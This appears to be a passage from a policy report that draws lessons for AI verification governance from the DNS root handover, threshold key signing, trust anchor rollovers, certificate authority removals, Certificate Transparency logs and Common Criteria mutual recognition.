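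In practice, NTIA only checked that ICANN had followed its own policies. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* finds no record of NTIA ever refusing a change. But a government with a veto can influence a decision without using the veto. In 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans had complained. ICANN rejected the domain the following year and did not approve it until 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the American request may not have been decisive, but only the United States could have blocked the domain's addition to the root zone.

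### The handover

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the United States monitored internet traffic. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and eight other internet organisations called for ICANN and the IANA functions to be globalised faster, with all governments on an equal footing. Their statement was awkward for the US government, because these organisations had generally sided with it against proposals to give the United Nations control of the internet. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, who had condemned the surveillance in a speech at the UN, agreed to host a summit on internet governance in April 2014.

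NTIA (2014) announced a month before the summit that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. ICANN's chairman denied that the decision had any connection with Snowden. The promise to withdraw dated from 1998, but it is hard to believe that Snowden's disclosures had no effect on the timing.

NTIA required the plan to have broad support and to strengthen the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share decisions. The plan also had to keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of those who used the IANA functions and keep the internet open. NTIA refused to accept any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out the state control that Russia, China, Iran and India preferred.

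CircleID (2014) gathered early reactions. The head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that many Americans feared would take over, welcomed the announcement. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, warned that ICANN, like all organisations, wanted autonomy and that others would have to keep it in check. During the negotiations, ICANN's members won new powers over its board.

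Congress was suspicious from the start. ICANN (2014) collected early statements, including one from a member who insisted that "under no circumstances" should the contract go to a government. Congress then barred NTIA from spending money on the handover for two consecutive years, and the contract, due to end in September 2015, ran for another year. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the plan would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, tried and failed to extend the ban through a spending bill. Four state attorneys general sued to stop the handover. A judge in Texas rejected their request on the afternoon of 30 September, hours before the contract expired, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*.

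On 1 October NTIA stopped approving changes to the root zone, and no one took over that role. PTI, which ICANN had set up in August, now sends changes directly to Verisign under a contract that ICANN and Verisign signed on 28 September. The handover was legally reversible in at least some respects, and in 2018 NTIA asked the public whether to reverse it, but did not do so.

### What still ties the root to the United States

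ICANN, PTI and Verisign are American, as are nine of the twelve root server operators. Three of those nine are part of the US government: NASA, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Army Research Laboratory. The three operators outside the US are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

The contract between ICANN and Verisign falls under California law, with arbitration in Los Angeles. It allows Verisign to suspend its services to comply with the law, including by "delaying, denying, deleting, freezing, or transferring the Root Zone File". Verisign must warn ICANN first, unless that law forbids a warning, and the suspension does not count as a breach. The clause covers the laws of any government, but the main concern is an American order, because Verisign has its headquarters in Virginia. Nobody has publicly reported Verisign using this power.

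If a suspension seriously disrupted the service for more than a week, ICANN could start looking for a replacement or take over the work itself under an emergency plan. That would help if Verisign had misread the law, but it would help less against a valid American order, which could bind ICANN as well. US sanctions law already applies to both. ICANN and Verisign renewed the contract for eight years in October 2024, and ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) left the suspension clause unchanged.

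Verisign now does its work on the root zone under a contract with ICANN. *Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, is therefore out of date in complaining that Verisign answers only to the US government for this work. The paper also complains that outsiders can learn little about Verisign's master server. That complaint has some merit, because although ICANN may publish Verisign's monthly performance figures, Verisign's analysis of why it missed a target stays confidential.

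### How far the comparison with AI verification goes

The root has run well since the handover. A draft of ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* found no area in which PTI had performed poorly. At least part of the root's maintenance is also cheap, as ICANN's contract with Verisign sets the company's fee at $25,000 a month.

This is weaker evidence for a similar AI steward than it looks, because the parties listed in the root zone want to be listed. In 2026, for example, Ireland's minister, the university and the company all agreed on the country's entry. An AI evaluator will sometimes have to report that a developer's model failed, and the developer's government may try to suppress the result. NTIA's clean record is also weak evidence, because it approved changes that the parties had already agreed on.

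In the more informative Irish dispute of 2011, IANA did nothing when the parties disagreed, and this did no harm because every .ie address kept working. A steward of AI verification infrastructure can rarely wait so safely. If it waits for agreement on whether a signing key is stolen, the thief can keep forging attestations, but if it suspends the key at the first complaint, a rival can shut down a developer by complaining. Someone has to decide which of these errors to risk before the first dispute, and the root's practice of waiting for consent doesn't help with that decision.

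The threat of leaving also works differently for the DNS root than for AI verification. A country that set up its own root would risk cutting its citizens off from part of the internet, so few want to try. But they could if ICANN behaved badly enough, which gives ICANN a reason to behave well. A state that leaves an AI verification scheme may lose some market access, but it also escapes inspection. The states with the most to hide could therefore threaten to leave most credibly, and could use that threat to soften the findings.

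Mistakes are also easier to spot in the DNS root than in AI test results. Anyone can download the root zone file and see whether an entry such as .ie is missing. A regulator who receives a score from a secret test cannot check it this way, and publishing the score in many places would not help.

The comparison fits the shared record of revoked keys much better than it fits testing. Like the root, that record is a short public list, everyone needs the same copy, and the steward could keep most contested judgements out of it. PTI takes its country codes from a standard that another organization maintains. Similarly, a revocation steward could record that a chip maker or an agreed laboratory had declared a key stolen, without investigating the theft. Libya and the caretaker episode suggest that the steward would still face some judgements, so it would need rules for cases such as a bankrupt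 chip maker or two bodies each claiming to speak for the same laboratory.

Independent publishers would be useful for the same record, since a steward trying to hide a revocation would have to stop all of them from publishing it. How long they could resist a captured steward depends on how long its signatures stay valid. A list valid for months would give them time to organise a replacement, but a regulator relying on an old copy would miss recent key thefts. For stolen keys, an old list is probably the greater danger, which is a reason to use short-lived signatures and split control of the signing key, so that the publishers are not the main defence.

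Dividing the work among several organisations gives little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. ICANN and Verisign can catch each other's errors, but an American court could give both the same order. For AI verification, at least some of the key holders and publishers would have to be outside the jurisdiction of the state that hosts the steward.

The United States expected to give up its veto over changes to the DNS root zone file within two years of promising to do so, but it took 18. It had never formally used the veto, and the file's contents rarely mattered to it, yet Congress nearly stopped the handover. A state with a veto over AI verification would have far more to lose by giving it up, because it could use the veto to protect its own developers or hold back a rival's. It would be safer never to give one state a veto than to rely on that state to give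 it up later.

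## Splitting control of the signing keys

A government that can give orders to the holder of a signing key effectively controls the key. The usual defence is a threshold rule, which requires at least k of n key holders to agree before the key can be used. ICANN applies such a rule to the master key of the DNS root, which authenticates the key that Verisign uses to sign the root zone each day. A threshold rule does offer protection, but less than it appears to, because it depends on who the holders are and what happens when they refuse.

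### A ceremony in El Segundo

On 12 August 2026, PTI, the ICANN affiliate that keeps the root zone's records, brought out the master key for an afternoon ceremony in El Segundo, California. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the ceremony was held mainly to sign the key that Verisign would use from October to December. PTI holds these ceremonies about every three months, either in El Segundo or at a second site in Virginia.

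The master key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without revealing it. PTI's staff run the ceremony. An administrator works through a script, controllers open the safes and an internal witness watches. But the staff are not supposed to activate the device by themselves, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to take part. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each has a credential in a locked deposit box at the site and takes home only the key to the box. The three insert their credentials one at a time and stay for as long as the device is active. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so security depends on the safes, the boxes and the people in the room.

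PTI streamed the August ceremony live and filmed it with three audit cameras. It published the footage, the annotated script, the logs of the signing computer and the security module, and a copy of the computer's operating system, so outsiders can check what was signed. IANA (2026) reports that the master key has passed sixteen audits in a row without an exception. Under the policy, no signature may last more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead, so PTI must normally return to the officers at least twice a year.

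Another group, the seven Recovery Key Share Holders, protects against the loss of the devices. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the master key, and each holder has one share of the key that decrypts them. Any five holders can rebuild that decryption key. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

IANA does not explain why it chose thresholds of three and five, but they suit the two jobs. Ceremonies are frequent, and with a threshold of three, one can go ahead even if four officers cannot attend. Recovery is rare and more dangerous, because it rebuilds the key that opens every backup. A higher threshold therefore makes sense, but it also means that losing any three shares makes recovery impossible.

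Five officers probably could not stop a ceremony by staying away, even though the two left would be too few under the normal rules. If the officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows PTI staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, and sign without the officers. If neither site is usable, staff may make a temporary master key elsewhere and publish it as the new trust anchor. The procedure is for "unforeseen events beyond the control" of the operator, and PTI could argue that a boycott is one. A committee of the operator approves any departure from the key management policy.

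There are good reasons for this emergency procedure. If the signatures expired, every resolver that checks them would stop working properly, and the pandemic showed that officers can be unable to travel. But the procedure makes the officers more like witnesses than co-owners of the key. If an American court ordered ICANN to sign something improper, the officers could refuse to help and make the order public, but they couldn't stop the staff from getting to the device. If rival states shared a key, a similar procedure would give the state that hosts the safe an obvious way to get at the key.

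### How to share a secret

The standard method of splitting a key comes from a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It relies on the fact that at least two points are needed to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and calculates each holder's share from the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, where x is the holder's number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Holder 1 gets 8, holder 2 gets 11 and holder 3 gets 14. Holder 4 gets 0, because 17 divided by 17 leaves no remainder, and holder 5 gets 3.

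If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, the line rises by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives the secret, f(0) = 8 − 3 = 5. Any other pair gets the same answer, as long as they work with remainders. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 6 would fit a slope of 2, and a secret of 0 would fit a slope of 8.

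The scheme uses a parabola to require three holders, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1, and real systems replace 17 with a very large prime.

A key split into shares is exposed when it is split and when it is reassembled, because whoever does either knows the whole key. PTI deals with this by generating the backup key inside a security module and exporting only the shares. The Crypto Officers' threshold works differently. The master key is stored whole inside the device, which will not sign until three officers have inserted their credentials. This arrangement depends on trusting the device's manufacturer, because a hidden way around the check would let somebody sign without any officers. A state that distrusts a foreign chip maker has little reason to trust a foreign maker of security modules.

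Rivals can avoid the shared device. Using methods known since the 1990s, holders can each apply their share of the key and combine the results into one ordinary signature, without ever assembling the key. A simpler approach is for each holder to have a separate key and for the relying party's software to count valid signatures. Each bloc can then keep its key on its own territory, in its own hardware, and everyone can see who signed. But every relying party's software must contain the list of holders and the threshold, so changing them is more work.

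### What a bloc can do

A threshold sets how many holders must sign, but holders who take orders from the same government will act as one. Suppose at least k of n holders must sign, and a bloc controls b of the holders. The bloc can sign alone if b ≥ k. It can block a signature if b > n − k, because the other n − b holders are then too few to reach the threshold.

Take nine holders in three blocs of three:

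| Threshold | Can one bloc sign alone? | Can two blocs overrule the third? | Can one bloc block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 to 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 | No | No | Yes |

With a threshold of five, any two blocs can overrule the third, because together they have six holders. With a threshold of seven, six holders are not enough, so each bloc has a veto. Any threshold that protects a bloc from being overruled also gives it a veto. The n − b holders outside a bloc can overrule it if they number at least k, and otherwise the bloc has a veto. Cryptography cannot change this, so the member states have to decide which risk to accept.

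The exact number within each row still matters, because blocs are not always united. If seven signatures are required, a bloc can use its veto only if all three of its holders refuse, since a single dissenter could supply the seventh signature. If nine are required, any one holder can block signing, even just by losing a key. Seven is therefore better than nine if the blocs want vetoes. If four are required, a bloc that wants to sign needs to bribe or threaten only one outsider, compared with three if six are required.

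Low thresholds also let two separate groups sign contradictory statements, which is possible whenever the threshold k is at most half the number of holders n (2k ≤ n). With nine holders and a threshold of four, one group could declare a chip's key stolen while another declared it sound. Everyone needs the same copy of the record of revoked keys, so its threshold should be more than half the holders. With a threshold of five, any two groups large enough to sign share at least one holder, who would have to sign both versions.

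Different actions can also have different thresholds, which would help with disputed reports of stolen keys. A steward could let five of nine holders suspend a key for two weeks but require seven to revoke it permanently. No bloc could suspend a rival's key by itself, and a suspension would lapse unless at least one holder from every bloc agreed to make it permanent. Two blocs could still suspend the same key repeatedly, so the rules would have to limit repeat suspensions.

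### The plan to divide the root key

The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007), written by a group of academics before the master key existed, proposed that no single organisation should hold it. Several non-governmental operators would each sign the root zone with their own keys, and a resolver could rely on any of them. This was meant to end American oversight of the root and keep the system running if one operator failed. But a resolver that accepted any operator's signature had a threshold of one, so a single rogue operator could send that resolver's users to a false root. The proposal relied on audits before publication to prevent this. One reader objected that the operators would have little choice but to blindly sign whatever file they received. Every threshold scheme faces this danger, because extra signatures add no protection if the key holders don't check what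 they sign.

In July 2008, the disclosure of a serious flaw in the DNS made signing more urgent. In early September, ICANN proposed to edit and sign the root zone and hold the master key. Three weeks later, VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) argued that a single holder could fail or be taken over by others who wanted control of the root, and suggested dividing authority over the key among the twelve root server operators. They would meet once a year at VeriSign's site in California to approve the next twelve months of signatures. VeriSign would store the key but could not use it without them.

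If all twelve operators took part, the threshold for signing would be five. Three of the twelve were outside the United States, so the nine American operators could have signed without them. Giving those three a veto would have required a threshold of at least ten, which would also have let any three American operators block a signature, including the three that belonged to the US government. The proposal described the operators as commercial, non-profit and educational, and did not mention that some were government agencies. A threshold of five was reasonable protection against one organisation's failure or misconduct, but it gave foreign governments no protection against the United States.

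The US government considered the idea that October. NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008) set out six ways to sign the root and asked for comments. The sixth used the threshold method to divide the master key among several operators. NTIA did not specify how many operators there would be or how many would be needed to sign, although its diagram of the option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, has six named boxes for operators and room for more. NTIA warned that more participants would make key management more complex, and applied the method only to the master key because the daily key is used too often. One commenter argued that a threshold would not help countries unwilling to depend on others, and wanted each country to have its own signature, with users choosing which to accept.

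NTIA received 55 comments and chose a simpler plan. NTIA, ICANN and VeriSign's *Implementing DNSSEC at the Root*, a set of slides from June 2009, gave ICANN the master key and VeriSign the daily one. The slides do not discuss the sixth option. They justify staying close to the existing roles as the way to move quickly and keep the DNS stable, and they summarise the comments as saying that signing was about data integrity, "not control". VeriSign had argued the opposite in its proposal, saying that whoever controls the master key has final authority over the root zone's contents. VeriSign was right, but by June 2009 it had agreed to the simpler plan.

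The idea partly survived. The Crypto Officers do roughly what VeriSign wanted the root server operators to do, but they are individuals, and PTI looks after the key instead of VeriSign. Everyone described the 2009 arrangement as temporary; ICANN (2009) stressed that it had to be interim, and the slides promised a review. Seventeen years later, ICANN's side still has the master key and Verisign still has the daily one. Governments that need AI verification quickly will be tempted to let one organisation hold the keys temporarily, and they should expect that organisation to keep them.

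### Who signs the rules for AI chips

The holders of the DNS master key mostly approve routine work. The choice of threshold matters more in the flexHEG proposals, in which a guarantee processor attached to each AI chip enforces rules on what the chip may do. Changing the rules requires signing new firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into each guarantee processor during assembly. They compare several ways of approving an update, each of which prevents one abuse but allows another.

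| Rule for updates | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign | A majority imposes rules aimed at one state | One approver blocks a rule that all the others consider urgent |
| A supermajority must sign | One approver blocks an urgent rule | The others throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses |
| Each update expires after a few months | A state keeps its chips on older, looser rules | An approver shuts down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update |
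| A majority can extend the current update | One approver shuts down everyone's chips | A majority agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the old ones for its own data centres |
| Expired chips fall back to a basic ruleset | A refusal to sign stops ordinary uses of AI | A bloc halts frontier research by refusing to sign |

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity for new rules, mainly because they think major states would insist on a veto anyway. The drawback is that the least cautious approver limits how cautious the whole system can be. Adding approvers makes this worse, since a larger group is likely to include a less cautious member. Small states could share one approver's seat.

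Under a supermajority, states could have different numbers of votes, and even a large company might negotiate for some. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes a state needs to block a rule at n − k, the total minus the threshold, which is one too few. With nine votes in total and a threshold of seven, a state needs three votes to block a rule, because if it has only two, the other seven are enough to pass it. A state that used their formula to negotiate its number of votes would have no veto.

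Expiry dates are the most dangerous item in the table, but without them owners might never install a stricter update. An approver that had secretly found a way around the guarantee processors on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Letting a majority of approvers extend the old update removes that threat unless there are only three approvers, because two of them would form a majority and could make demands of the third by refusing an extension.

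Secret extensions are harder to prevent, because a chip that receives one can't tell that a newer update exists. One remedy is for chips to attest which firmware they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit and keep using them. Another is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot approve two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A high threshold also helps. If seven of nine holders must approve new rules and five must approve an extension, at least 7 + 5 − 9 = 3 holders would have to sign both, going back on what they had just approved.

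The basic ruleset is the most attractive of these ideas. It would always allow small computations and perhaps most uses of finished models, so a veto would do much less damage. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, but think it would be very hard to build into the first versions. Some people might even welcome the abuse it would still allow, because they think frontier AI research should go ahead only with every major state's consent, though a state that is ahead in AI is unlikely to agree.

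Another option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. This would remove the fear of an oppressive update, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening the rules in response to a new danger. That seems a bad tradeoff for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

With nine holders in three blocs, a sensible compromise might be to require seven signatures for new rules and five for extensions. Each bloc could then veto new rules, but no bloc could shut down the chips alone. Two blocs together still could, but they would also stop their own chips unless they had a way around the rules.

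### Replacing a trust anchor

Signing keys and the devices that hold them eventually need replacing. Replacing a key is difficult because every relying party has a copy of the old trust anchor and has to accept the new one before the switch. ICANN has done this twice for the DNS root.

Most resolvers get a new master key automatically. ICANN publishes it in the root zone alongside the old one, which signs the list containing both. A resolver adds the new key to its trust anchors once the key has appeared there, properly signed, for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if someone who has stolen the old key tries to introduce a fake new one. Other resolvers get the new key through software updates, or an administrator installs it by hand.

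The first change was scheduled for October 2017. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the reports were confusing. Some reports listed keys that the root had never used, and some resolvers seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. ICANN postponed the change for a year. During that year, ICANN and Verisign found software developers who had not added the new key to their code and operators who were not yet using it. The switch on 11 October 2018 caused a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends blame on badly prepared organisations rather than the mechanism.

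ICANN had meant to change the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and PTI had to abandon a key it made in April 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the security modules that held it. PTI bought devices from a different vendor and made another key a year later. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, this key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before it was due to replace the old one.

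By July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that send reports had the new key. At the August ceremony PTI still made signatures for going ahead, for staying with the old key and for switching back afterwards, so that reversing the change would not require an emergency ceremony.

The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that the switch had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. A German newsletter, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found a few isolated failures but no large outages. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu, a common operating system, could no longer look up signed domains, which held up email.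 The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, but a revocation does not reach every resolver. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key more than seven years after ICANN revoked it. Those resolvers would presumably accept a false root zone from anyone who had a copy of that key.

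Replacing an anchor for AI verification would be easier in one respect, because a few dozen regulators can update their software faster than the operators of millions of resolvers can. Replacing one on AI chips would be harder, because a chip's owner may prefer to keep trusting an old key that allows looser rules, whereas everyone who runs a resolver wants it to keep working. A flexHEG device also has its approvers' keys installed at the factory. If every approver must sign and one loses its key, nobody can update the device again unless the designers have provided another way to replace a key. If only seven of nine approvers had to sign, the others could still update the device after two lost their keys.

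If the signing keys were replaced the way the root changes its key, a bloc could also turn a temporary majority into permanent control. The old key introduces the new one, so whoever can sign with the old key can choose its successor. If five of nine holders could replace the list of holders, two blocs could sign a new list that left out the third, and every device that followed the procedure would accept it. Changing the list should therefore take at least seven signatures, even if routine work takes only five. A bloc could then veto its own removal even if the others had caught it cheating, and the others would have to leave and start again with new keys.

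## Deciding whose certificates and test results count

A threshold rule sets how many key holders must sign, but each relying party must still decide whose signatures to believe. A regulator in country B that receives a test report from a laboratory in country A must make the same decision. On the web, a few browser makers decide which certificate issuers to trust on behalf of nearly everyone. For security products, governments have agreed to accept each other's certificates within limits. AI evaluation has no settled method yet for deciding whose results count, and in late 2026 the developer under test often chooses the tester.

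### How browsers choose certificate authorities

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not somebody intercepting the connection. The bank's server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser accepts the certificate if the signatures lead back to a root certificate on a list built into the browser or operating system. The four most important lists belong to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

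Four American browser makers more or less built the web's system of shared certification authorities without a treaty, although *Beyond Training* describes such authorities as something no single jurisdiction can build alone. Authorities and browser makers vote on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but any browser maker can add its own requirements. In 2019 most of the authorities voted against Google's proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed that limit the next year anyway, and the authorities complied because few customers would want certificates that didn't work on iPhones.

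Any certificate authority on a browser's trusted list can vouch for any website, so a breach at one authority can expose any site to impersonation. Suppose the list has 50 authorities and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A list of AI evaluators would have the same weakness if a pass from any of them were enough to enter every market.

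### Three authorities that lost their place

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not disclose the breach. It missed one that covered Google's sites, which somebody used to intercept Iranians' connections to Gmail. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which appeared only because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser. Hardly any other website had this protection.

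The browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by late September. It had passed its audits, although Fox-IT found a weak administrator password and no antivirus software on its servers. Many Dutch government services used DigiNotar's certificates, so Microsoft agreed, at the government's request, to delay the removal in the Netherlands for a week while the government replaced them.

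Symantec was much harder to remove. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30 per cent of the valid certificates on the web in early 2015. That year Google found that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In March 2017 Google accused it of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Chrome did not fully stop trusting Symantec's old certificates until October 2018, after Symantec had sold the business to a competitor. Google had announced its own certificate authority two months before the accusation. The evidence against Symantec was good, but a gatekeeper will always look suspect if it competes with the firms it judges.

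Entrust, a Canadian-founded authority, lost its place in 2024 without any known attack. It had issued more than 26,000 certificates with a formatting error and then delayed revoking them. After a series of such failures, Google concluded that Entrust's promises to improve were worth little. This time Google chose a gentler method. Chrome rejected certificates that Entrust issued after a date in November 2024 but accepted older ones until they expired. This gave websites time to switch, so Google could punish Entrust without breaking thousands of sites.

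A regulator could treat a discredited AI laboratory in the same way, by refusing its new reports and retesting the models it had already passed. This works only if the laboratory can be replaced. If one evaluator had tested a third of the models on the market, the regulator would face the same problem the browser makers had with Symantec, and would probably wait too long to act.

### Europe tries to overrule the browsers

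In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise certificates from authorities approved by any EU member state. These certificates, called qualified website authentication certificates, also give the legal identity of a site's owner. The Commission had a reasonable complaint, since four American organisations were deciding which European authorities could do business on the web. Researchers worried that a government could misuse an authority that browsers could not remove. In 2019 Kazakhstan had told its citizens to install a state certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate.

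More than 500 researchers signed an open letter against the European text in late 2023. They objected mainly that one careless or dishonest national supervisor could expose users in all 27 member states. The final regulation, adopted in 2024, still requires browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity, but its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections. A browser maker may also take precautions against a particular certificate if it has substantiated concerns about a breach. It must then explain the precautions in writing to the Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates. If the supervisor leaves the certificate authority's status unchanged, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions.

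That last step gives the final word to the state that approved the authority. For AI evaluators, it would mean that A's government could approve a laboratory, hear B's complaint about it and then tell B to keep accepting its reports. The order of events is still sensible, because a relying party that suspects a forgery needs to be able to act at once and argue afterwards. But somebody other than the accused laboratory's own government should hear the appeal.

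### Logs that anyone can check

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks because only the victims saw them. Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to fix this problem, and Chrome has required it for every new certificate since 2018. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several public logs, and each log returns a signed, dated promise to publish it. Chrome rejects any certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs. A forger who wants Chrome to accept a false certificate therefore has to submit it to public logs, where others can find it. Chrome also used the dates on these promises to tell which Entrust certificates were new.

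A log operator might quietly delete an entry, so the log has a structure that exposes deletions. Take a log with four certificates. The operator hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get a, hashes h3 and h4 together to get b, then hashes a and b together to get a single value, which it signs. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and a. The checker hashes the certificate to get h3, hashes that with h4 to get b, hashes a with b and compares the result with the signed value. Changing any certificate would change that value. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

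An operator could still keep two complete logs and show a different one to each country. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses sign the log's final value, each after checking that the log extends the version it last signed. More than half of the witnesses should have to sign, as with key holders. This would suit the record of revoked keys, because witnesses don't have to judge whether a key was stolen, and rival states could each run a witness cheaply.

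Logs reduce the power of any single authority, but browser makers still decide which logs count. Until 2022, Chrome required one of the promises to come from a log run by Google.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a state-owned Croatian authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service run by the American company Cloudflare, in what Fina called internal tests. All 12 were in public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, despite its own monitoring, until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025. Of the four list keepers, only Microsoft trusted Fina, so users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari were not at risk, a protection that a single worldwide list would not have given them.

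### What a log could do for AI verification

Certificate Transparency works because a domain owner such as Google knows which certificates it requested and can spot any others in the log. With attestations, there is often nobody in a position to notice a false one. If Nvidia wrongly certified a key held outside any chip, no data centre would notice, and if a developer and a chip maker colluded to forge an attestation for a model, neither would report it. A log of chip certificates would still help inspectors, who could compare the number of certified chips with the factory's output. It would also stop a chip maker from backdating a certificate.

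Evaluation reports present a different problem, because the main risk is that some are never published. A developer could commission five evaluations and publish only the best. A log can prevent this if the evaluator has to register each test before it starts, with the model version, the method and the reporting deadline. A regulator would then see four registrations without results. Registration could reveal that a company was about to release a new model, but the evaluator could avoid this by publishing only a hash of the details at first and revealing them later. It would have to add a long random number to the details before hashing them, because otherwise a rival could guess the details and check each guess against the hash.

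A competent and an incompetent laboratory leave equally tidy entries in a log, so the regulator still has to trust whoever approved the laboratory.

### How governments came to accept each other's certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer writes down what its product should protect and against whom, then pays a licensed private laboratory to test those claims. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates, and the arrangement now has more than 30 members, though neither China nor Russia belongs. Some members accept certificates without issuing any, so a country with no laboratories can still benefit. Certification bodies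 inspect each other periodically, and a member can refuse a certificate on grounds such as national security.

The standard has seven assurance levels, and until 2014 members recognised certificates up to the fourth. A higher level means the manufacturer's claims were checked more thoroughly, but those claims can be modest. Windows 2000 reached level four in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, an assumption that did not hold on the internet. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives an AI example of the same fault. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

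Secrecy made such mistakes hard to correct. In 2008, researchers at Cambridge tapped card details from two widely used payment terminals with little more than a bent paper clip. The payments industry had described the terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated", but the British certification body had never certified them, and the industry would not release the evaluation reports.

In 2014 the members reduced the range of certificates they had to recognise. A certificate above level two now counts in other countries only if the laboratory tested the product against a shared set of requirements for its type, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together. Members recognise all other certificates only up to level two. Testing at the higher levels had depended too much on each laboratory's judgement, so a level-four certificate from one country might not mean the same as one from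 another. The United States in particular wanted results that a second laboratory could repeat. European members kept a separate agreement that recognises higher levels, especially for smart cards, where a few experienced laboratories know each other's work well.

Even with 16 years of experience and products that stay the same during a test, the Common Criteria members found that wide recognition was safe only for narrow, repeatable checks. AI evaluators have less experience, and the systems they test are less stable. A mutual recognition agreement for AI would do well to begin where the Common Criteria ended up, with a few tests that give the same result in two laboratories. States that trust each other more could recognise more tests without requiring other members to do the same.

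### What ten governments have agreed about testing

The closest thing to shared requirements for AI tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members confirmed the new name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator.

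The network has run three main joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its handling of different languages. They found that small differences in method changed the results.

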